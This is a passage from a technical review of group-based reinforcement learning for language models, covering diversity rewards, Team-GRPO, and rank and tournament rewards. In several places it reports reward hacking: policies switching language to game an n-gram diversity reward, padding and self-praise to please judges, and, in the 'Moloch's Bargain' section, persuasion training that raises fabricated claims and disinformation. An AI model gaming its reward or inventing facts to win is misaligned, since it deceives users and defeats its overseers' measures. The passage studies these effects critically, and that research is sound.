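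|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, G = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 88% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 1.16 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 1.23 |
| REINFORCE | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 1.25 |
| True gradient | 54% | 29% | 14% | 4% | 1.32 |

In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the absolute differences between the trained and predicted probabilities added up to less than 0.02. Clipping does not change the point at which the expected update is zero. In simulations that reused each batch for up to eight rounds of updates, the policies still ended close to the predictions.

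### When a larger bonus is enough

Raising λ can restore the bonus's full weight if the bonus is symmetric, meaning that both answers in a pair receive the same amount from it. λ has to be multiplied by 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), which is 3 for four answers and 7/3 for eight. In the four-option test, tripling λ at G = 4 moved GRPO's policy to the one that maximises the group reward. With two answers, no multiplier helps because the bonus has zero weight.

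A reward that multiplies quality by distance is not symmetric. For two completely different answers with qualities of 0.8 and 0.5 and λ = 2, the bonuses are 1.6 and 1.0. Each bonus consists of an equal part of 1.3 and a difference of +0.3 or −0.3. The difference only moves reward from one answer to the other, so it does not affect the true gradient. GRPO weakens the equal part and strengthens the difference, and raising λ enlarges both.

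No value of λ can therefore make GRPO's update equal the true gradient for such a reward, but the resulting shortfall in performance shrinks quickly as the group size G grows. Gao and colleagues calculated where training would settle for graded qualities and continuous distances. With the best λ, GRPO would reach 11% of the optimal group objective at G = 2, 89% at G = 4 and 96% at G = 8. With the original λ, it would reach 0.3%, 61% and 70% at the same group sizes.

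Larger groups do not help with every reward. One reward multiplies correctness by the number of different strategies in the group. In the calculations, GRPO reached 67% of the maximum group objective with two answers per group but only 44% with eight, because it settled on a single correct strategy. For one form of pass@k training, in which the correct answers share a fixed reward, GRPO reached the maximum at every group size tested.

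### Paying each answer for its contribution

Team-GRPO, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, asks how the group's reward would change if one answer were missing. Let R be the total reward of the whole group, and let R₋ᵢ be the total after removing answer i and recalculating the other rewards without it. The advantage is

$$A_i = R - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R_{-i}$$

which equals G times the change that answer i makes to the average reward. The subtracted term does not depend on answer i, so it drops out of the average update like an ordinary baseline. The first term is the group's total reward, which supplies α = +1.

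In the group with two copies and one different answer, the total is 4.7. Removing the different answer leaves 1.6, and removing a copy leaves 3.9.

| Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, quality 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.03 | −1.15 |
| Copy, quality 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.03 | −1.15 |
| Different, quality 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.07 | +2.30 |

Removing one of two answers leaves no pair to compare, so for G = 2 Team-GRPO instead subtracts an estimate of the group's total reward from the actual total. The program bases the estimate on the other answer's quality and on averages over the batch. In the example with two answers of quality 0.8, the total is 4.8 if they differ and 1.6 if they do not. With an estimate of 3.2, two different answers would each receive +1.6 and two copies would each receive −1.6.

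For rewards built from pairwise distances, the recalculation needs only arithmetic on distances already computed. If a judge has to score the group as a whole, the recalculation needs G extra judge calls. The updates are also noisier than RLOO's. At one random policy, after adjusting for scale, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of RLOO for groups of 4 to 16, and more than five times for groups of 3.

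Gao and colleagues trace the idea of rewarding marginal contributions to earlier work on systems with many agents. They show that several recent methods are special cases, including Walder and Karkhanis's estimator for max@k and the diversity bonus in *SetPO* (2026). *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) scores and compares several groups generated under the same conditions, then gives more of a diverse group's credit to the candidates that contributed most to its diversity.

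### Collapse onto the majority answer

When a policy is trained to match survey answers, the wrong sign of α can make it always give the majority answer. For the question with 60% yes and 40% no, sampled in groups of two, matching answers earn equal rewards and produce no update. If the answers differ, yes earns 1.2 and no earns 0.8. Yes therefore receives a positive advantage in every group that produces an update, even if the policy already says yes 95% of the time, and training ends with a policy that always says yes.

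GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the distribution of answers in many countries. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult of a given country, sampling 256 answers per step for 200 steps. They tested it on 510 unseen questions. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the policy's proportions and the human proportions, and was 0.197 before training. The table also shows where each method would settle on the question with a 60% target.

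| Method | Yes, G = 2 | Yes, G = 4 | Yes, G = 8 | Error, G = 2 | Error, G = 4 | Error, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 100% | 80% | 73% | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| GRPO, penalty for matching doubled | 100% | 65% | 62% | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| REINFORCE | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.131 | not run | not run |
| Team-GRPO | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO more than doubled the error. After this training, at least 90% of the model's answers to an item were the same on 97% of the test items, compared with 17% of items before training and 0.5% after Team-GRPO. Spread scaling made no useful difference. Across 13 combinations of method and group size, the predicted share of the most common answer correlated with the measured share at 0.995.

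With groups of four or eight, GRPO ended slightly closer to human opinion than the untrained model, so the collapse that makes training harmful is specific to groups of two. The second row shows a method by Arabi and colleagues that also subtracts the group mean but doubles the penalty for matching answers. At G = 8, doubling the penalty was enough to match Team-GRPO. Much of GRPO's remaining error therefore comes from using too small a penalty when subtracting the group mean.

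Arabi and colleagues independently derived part of the same theory. They prove that, with their reward, subtracting the group mean adds a push of size 1/G towards fewer distinct answers, where G is the group size. With their groups of 64, this changes the final policy by at most 0.016 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability).

The task was to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could usually identify such distributions but not follow them. When told that a coin comes up heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68% before training and 4% after. On survey questions and draws from an urn, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond sampling noise.

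Arabi and colleagues also tried a reward that depends only on whether an answer is too common or too rare in the group, not on the size of the difference. It worked about as well for common outcomes but failed for rare ones. With 64 answers per group, an outcome with a target probability of 0.1% is absent from most groups, and so looks too rare in them, until the policy gives it a probability of about 1.1%.

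### Better single answers, fewer different ones

NoveltyBench tests open-ended requests, such as naming a horse or picking a random prime number. It takes ten answers to each prompt and counts how many are distinct. Its utility score adds up the quality of the answers that differ from earlier ones, with less weight on later answers. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 4,000 other prompts. The reward was quality times (1 + 2D), with distance measured between numerical representations of the answers' meanings. The results are averages over three runs.

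| Training | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

GRPO produced the best single answers, so it may be the better choice for someone who reads only one. Team-GRPO's first answers scored about half a point lower at G = 2, and it kept the original model's variety but added little to it. When asked for a random prime below 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes.

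Reducing the diversity weight from 2 to 1 helped GRPO at G = 2, as the two-answer formula predicts, but its utility of 3.83 was below that of the untrained model. GRPO had also moved further from the original model. At equal distances, Team-GRPO still led by 0.84 points of utility. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the answers to a subset of 100 prompts, Team-GRPO again had more variety and higher utility, and GRPO again had better first answers.

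### The case for ordinary group baselines

According to Gao and colleagues, the GAPO paper argues that its update is unbiased because the reward does not contain the model's parameters. This premise is correct, and Gao and colleagues rely on it in their own proof. It means that training does not have to differentiate the reward. But the reward still depends on the sampled answers, and the parameters determine how likely those are, so the premise does not make the baseline independent of the answer being evaluated.

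In GAPO's main use, the bias may not matter. GAPO is meant to make all valid answers equally likely, so the policy has no majority answer to collapse onto. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, weakening the penalty for repetition in this case slows training but doesn't change where it ends, provided that groups have more than two answers. Anschel and colleagues report more varied answers with no loss of accuracy on standard tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

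The same reasoning applies to *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to control which language a model writes in. After training on correctness alone, the model's solutions were concentrated in Chinese on GSM8K and in Spanish on MATH. Rewards for matching target proportions moved the language shares towards the targets but reduced accuracy somewhat. One target gave equal shares to five languages, and the other gave equal shares to three and excluded the other two. The formula predicts no shift for either target under the paper's simplest reward, which compares each language's share with its target. An uneven target, such as 60% and 40%, would be a harder test. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards they derive from other measures of mismatch are biased in finite groups.

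DARLING is stronger evidence that a group baseline can work with a diversity reward, because it has to balance variety against quality. Li and colleagues used groups of eight and subtracted the group mean. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench fell from 5.28 to 2.08 after GRPO on quality alone, but rose to 5.49 with DARLING. DARLING's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, was 55.2%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO on quality alone. On competition mathematics, DARLING beat ordinary GRPO on pass@1 by 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. On pass@128, it beat GRPO by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

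These gains are compatible with the identity, since part of the bonus remains in a group of eight. The way DARLING measures difference may also explain why it preserved variety when Gao and colleagues' GRPO run with eight answers did not. Its classifier only decides whether two answers are the same or different. In the calculations, GRPO at G = 8 reached 93% of the best group objective with this kind of measure and 70% with continuous distances. Training DARLING's model with its own classifier and Team-GRPO's advantages would show how much variety the group baseline still removes.

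Other design choices in DARLING mattered at least as much as including a bonus. With spread scaling, the number of distinct answers was only 3.35. Li and colleagues attribute this lower number to noise in the quality scores, which the division magnifies when the scores are close together. They also tried measuring variety by counting four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. With this measure, the policy often raised its reward on mathematics problems by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and pass@1 was lower than with GRPO on quality alone.

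Gao and colleagues propose a replacement for ordinary baselines, so they have an interest in finding that those baselines fail. That matters little for the identity, because its proof is short and Arabi and colleagues' result confirms a special case. It matters more for the training results, which come from one team and one base model. These results favour Team-GRPO most clearly with two answers per prompt. On the survey questions with eight answers, both the doubled penalty and Poly-EPO, an earlier method that scores sets of answers, had slightly lower errors than Team-GRPO, but the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs.

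## Rankings and tournaments as rewards

A diversity reward such as DARLING's still needs a quality score for each answer. A judge can often choose the better of two reports or stories more easily than it can score each one consistently, so some methods reward an answer by its rank in the group or by how many comparisons it wins.

### What a rank discards

Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 9.0, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0. Each answer's rank reward is the share of the other three that it beats. The table shows the GRPO advantages, with spread scaling, for the raw scores and for the rank rewards.

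| Score | Rank reward | Advantage from the score | Advantage from the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.34 |
| 2.2 | 2/3 | −0.54 | +0.45 |
| 2.1 | 1/3 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −0.61 | −1.34 |

Ranking discards the size of the differences between scores. Suppose four answers score 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 9.0. If the 9.0 is a reward model error, ranking limits the damage, because the outlier no longer makes every other answer's advantage negative. But if the top answer really is far better, ranking loses that information, because it treats the step from 2.2 to 9.0 the same as the step from 2.0 to 2.1.

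Ranks also have a fixed scale, which reward-model scores lack. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, attribute this to how reward models learn from pairs of answers. Training minimises log(1 + e^(−δ)), where δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. Widening this gap from 5 to 10 still lowers the loss, from 0.0067 to 0.00005, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. GRPO already solves part of this problem by subtracting the group mean, which cancels a shift in the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation, which cancels a stretch. Ranks also limit the effect of a single extreme score.

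Ranks also produce fewer ties. In one comparison by Niu and colleagues, 48% of the data gave a training signal when a checker marked answers right or wrong, and all of it did when a model ranked them. But if two answers are equally good, ranking one above the other adds noise.

### Four answers that all improve

Suppose a policy writes four answers that deserve 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. After more training, it writes four that deserve 6, 7, 8 and 9.

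| Answer | True quality before | True quality after | Rank reward before | Rank reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Third | 4 | 7 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Worst | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If every answer's score rises by three points, or every score falls by three, the rank rewards don't change. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate is always one half and no policy can raise it. Gao and colleagues prove that a group baseline slightly amplifies the comparison.

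This doesn't harm the update, because subtracting the group mean from the true qualities would cancel the improvement too. But the trainer can no longer use the average reward to track progress. With absolute scores, the average would rise from 4.5 to 7.5, whereas the average win rate stays the same however much the answers improve. Some tournament rewards have an average that can change, but it depends on how consistently the same answers win, not on how good they are.

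Yang and colleagues use the reward curve in Tournament-GRPO only to check that the reward program works normally, not as a sign of convergence. They measure progress on a separate benchmark.

### Tournament-GRPO

In Tournament-GRPO, the policy answers each research question eight times, searching the web and reading pages before it writes each report. Before training, GPT-4o writes five to seven grading criteria for every question.

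The program shuffles the eight reports and splits them into pairs. A judge reads each pair along with the question and the criteria, and picks a winner. The winner earns one point and advances. The judge then compares the four winners in two new pairs, and the last two reports in a final. This takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls. The champion ends with three points, the other finalist with two, two reports with one each and four with none. In another version, the judge picks the best two from each set of four until two reports remain, which takes three calls.

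The result of a single tournament depends heavily on the draw. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best report meets the best one in the first round one time in seven and earns no points. The program therefore runs several tournaments with fresh draws and adds up the points. It rescales the totals so that the top report gets 1 and the bottom one gets 0, adds 1 to the score of any report in the required format, and passes the result to GRPO. Since half the reports in each tournament earn no points, a policy might gain from taking risks, as people do when only the top ranks win prizes.

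Repeating the tournament also averages out inconsistent judgments. In a published example with two pairwise tournaments, the top report had only three points in total. A champion earns three points in a single tournament, so the two tournaments must have had different champions, each of which lost in the first round of the other tournament. A judge with a consistent order of preference would have chosen the same champion both times.

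#### The gain and the cost

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, and tested it on Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks. Five of their baselines score each report separately, giving it either one overall score or a score for each criterion. A sixth compares all 28 pairs of reports and uses each report's win rate. The untrained model scored 32.1.

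| Reward | Judge calls per question | Training hours | Score after 600 steps | Score after 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 or more | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

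The tournaments in the table are between pairs, and the hours are for the comparison at 600 steps. The highest score after 1,100 steps was 55.09, from eight tournaments among sets of four, which take 24 judge calls. That is 4.38 points above the best baseline, GDPO, a separate-score method that reached 50.71. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 4.52 points because they treat the comparison of all pairs, which scored 50.57, as the strongest baseline.

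Even that figure overstates the method's advantage, because it compares the best of ten tournament settings with baselines tried in far fewer settings. The ten settings average 51.8, only about one point above the best baseline. Each result comes from a single training run, and adding tournaments has no consistent effect on the score. Using three tournaments gave the best score after 600 steps but the worst of the table's tournament results after 1,100.

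Training with one tournament took five times as long as training with a single score per report, although it needs no more judge calls. Each further tournament added only three to five hours, so most of the extra time must come from something other than judge calls.

The same model acted as judge in training and in the test, so the policy could have learned that judge's particular preferences. To check this, Yang and colleagues had a different Qwen model grade the policies from step 600. The four settings tested used one to four tournaments among sets of four, and all of them beat every baseline. They scored 38.6 to 43.1, against 35.5 for the comparison of all pairs. Two and four tournaments did best under both judges. However, the two judges may share preferences because they come from the same model family. On a benchmark of professional health questions, the best of four settings with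 tournaments between pairs beat the comparison of all pairs by less than one point, and the other three did slightly worse than it.

### Ranking a whole group at once

Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), the method of Niu and colleagues, replaces the series of contests with a model that reads four answers together and outputs their order. For tasks without a checker, the reward depends only on the rank r, where 1 is best and r_max is worst:

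$$\text{reward} = \frac{r_{\max}-r}{r_{\max}-1}$$

Four ranked answers therefore earn 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, as in the earlier example. For tasks with a checker, the rank adds a small bonus to the right-or-wrong reward c:

$$\text{reward} = c + 0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r}-1\right)$$

With eight ranked answers, the bonus is 0.100 for the first, 0.076 for the fourth and zero for the last. The program puts right answers ahead of wrong ones, then shorter right answers ahead of much longer ones, and uses the ranking model's order only where these two rules don't decide.

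Without a further rule, training would make the lowest-ranked of eight right answers less likely. RLRR therefore limits the negative advantage of any right answer to −0.001 and the positive advantage of any wrong answer to +0.001. In a group of eight right answers, the top four still have positive advantages, and the probabilities of the other four barely change.

Niu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on WritingBench, a public test of writing in many fields. They used scores from two existing reward models as rewards, then the same scores converted to ranks.

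| Source of the reward | Used as scores | Used as ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| URM reward model | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| RLRR's ranking model | – | 81.3 |

The untrained model scored 70.1. Turning scores into ranks added 0.8 and 1.6 points, and switching to the new ranking model added another 6.6, so most of the improvement came from the new ranking model. Comparing answers side by side may have helped that model, but it was also trained on different data.

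An experiment with random ranks raises doubts about how much the order of answers contributes in mathematics. Over four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and RLRR 38.0%. When RLRR kept right answers ahead of wrong ones but shuffled the order within each class, it still averaged 37.5%, so about 70% of its gain over GRPO did not depend on the ranking model's judgments.

The limits on advantages may explain this. A group in which every answer is right gives GRPO no training signal, but even a random ranking of those answers makes some more likely and hardly any less likely, so right answers gain on average. However, GRPO did worse when Niu and colleagues replaced the group mean with a constant baseline of 0.5, which also reinforces groups of all right answers, and this counts against the explanation. With 16 answers per prompt, where groups that give GRPO no signal are rarer, GRPO and RLRR both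 averaged 55.4% over eight benchmarks.

Ranking took 79 GPU hours per 100 training steps, compared with 73 for a plain checker and 86 for a reward model that scores answers one by one.

### One random opponent

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 judgments. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 15 by choosing one answer at random as a temporary reference and comparing each of the others with it. An answer that beats the reference receives +1 and any other receives −1, and these numbers serve directly as the advantages. An answer's advantage, averaged over every possible choice of reference, depends on how many of the others it beats, so the method estimates the win rate with fewer judgments but more noise.

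An unusually good or bad reference would give nearly all the answers the same advantage. The program therefore keeps a group of 16 only if 4 to 12 answers beat the reference. Jia and colleagues also considered keeping a strong answer from an earlier round as the reference, but found that it soon became too easy to beat as the policy improved.

The judge writes criteria for the specific task, critiques both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. Only the order of the two scores counts. The judge was first trained on sample critiques from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by reinforcement learning with rewards for agreeing with recorded preferences between texts.

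With this judge, Jia and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write in Chinese without first showing it example answers. They compared it with the same model trained by GRPO, using an ordinary reward model that scored each response separately. To track progress, they built another scoring model, whose scores closely matched human judgments on 211 test prompts.

| Training | Their scoring model | WritingBench |
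|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Separate scores with GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Pairwise comparison (Writing-Zero) | 3.84 | 8.29 |

The model trained with separate scores began producing gibberish early in training, yet it had the highest WritingBench score in the table. An outside evaluation is therefore useful only if it does not share the training reward's weaknesses.

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the ordinary reward model, agreeing with recorded preferences on 57.5% of creative texts versus 64.7%, and on 54.8% of everyday texts versus 62.8%. Accuracy on existing texts evidently does not measure how reliable a judge remains once a policy trains against it. The two runs also used different update rules, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed to the judge alone.

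Human readers confirmed only part of the advantage. Jia and colleagues also applied the method to a model that had already learned from model answers. On 166 prompts, people preferred the trained model to its starting point 47 times, preferred the starting point 13 times, and found no difference on the rest. They also preferred the trained model to a version trained on separate scores, by 28 to 18, but chance could easily produce that difference.

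### Learning to please the judge

Some judge biases, such as a preference for one position, do little harm in training because the policy cannot exploit them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs for Jia and colleagues, it gave the higher score to the first text about 60% of the time. Their own judge at first favoured the second text, but after training on every pair in both orders, it preferred each position close to 50% of the time. A program can also shuffle the texts, as Tournament-GRPO does. Position bias then adds noise to the rewards, but the policy cannot get a better position by writing differently.

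The policy controls the length and style of its answers, so if a judge favours long texts, long answers win more often and training makes them more common. Like prizes for rank among workers, these rewards encourage anything that helps win the comparison, whether or not it improves the work.

Such a preference remains when the judge compares answers, and comparison can magnify it. Suppose four stories are equally good but differ in length, and the judge adds 0.1 points for each step up in length. If it scores the stories separately as 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3, the longest has a mean-centred advantage of 0.15. If it ranks them by the same small preference, the rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the longest has an advantage of 0.5. Spread scaling would remove this difference between the two methods, because it also enlarges the small gaps between the separate scores.

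Writing-Zero was nevertheless less prone to padding than the model trained on separate scores. Its answers averaged 1,292 in length, compared with 1,872. The two models differed more in how much of their text explained or praised the answer itself, at under 5% for Writing-Zero and 22% for the model with separate scores. One possible reason is that Writing-Zero's judge must write a critique of both texts before scoring them.

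To limit length, RLRR ranks shorter correct answers above longer correct ones. Without this rule, the average mathematics answer grew from 6,013 to 6,317 tokens, while accuracy hardly changed. The rule would be harder to justify for stories or reports, where a longer text may be better. A ranking also doesn't show which specific statements are false. Yang and colleagues list this among the limits of Tournament-GRPO and suggest combining the method with fact-checking.

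### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models judged by an audience that cannot check the facts. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

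For each source text, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and chose one. Rejection fine-tuning, the simpler training method, trained the model to reproduce the message most of them chose. Text feedback, the other method, also trained it to predict their comments. The model had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

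After training with text feedback, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions. The table gives the percentage of test messages that GPT-4o flagged for harmful content.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
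| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, all except disinformation in Llama's posts. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. In another, a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, where the article had reported at least 78.

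El and Zou present the results as relative increases, which make small changes look large. Their most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different runs. Llama's sales rose 6.3% after rejection fine-tuning, and its deceptive marketing rose 5.7% in the same run. The 14.0% rise came from Llama after text feedback.

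Some of the changes involve very few messages. The number of Qwen's sales pitches with misleading claims rose from about nine in 1,024 to about 13. El and Zou repeated the grading three times, which measures variation in the grader but not between training runs. Qwen also gained almost nothing in sales, so its deception rose without helping it win. Training on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase comes from competition rather than from fine-tuning itself.

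The results also depend on how the simulated audience is described. When the simulated people had only an age, sex, education, income and type of neighbourhood instead of a life story, misleading sales claims still rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

A test with real people supports the gain in persuasiveness. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The test covered only sales and did not measure whether people could detect false claims. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the harm.

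El and Zou did not train with GRPO, which they leave to future work. Unlike rejection fine-tuning, GRPO would also make the losing message less likely and draw new messages after each update. It would reinforce the same audience preferences, but the experiments do not show whether false claims would become more or less common than under rejection fine-tuning.
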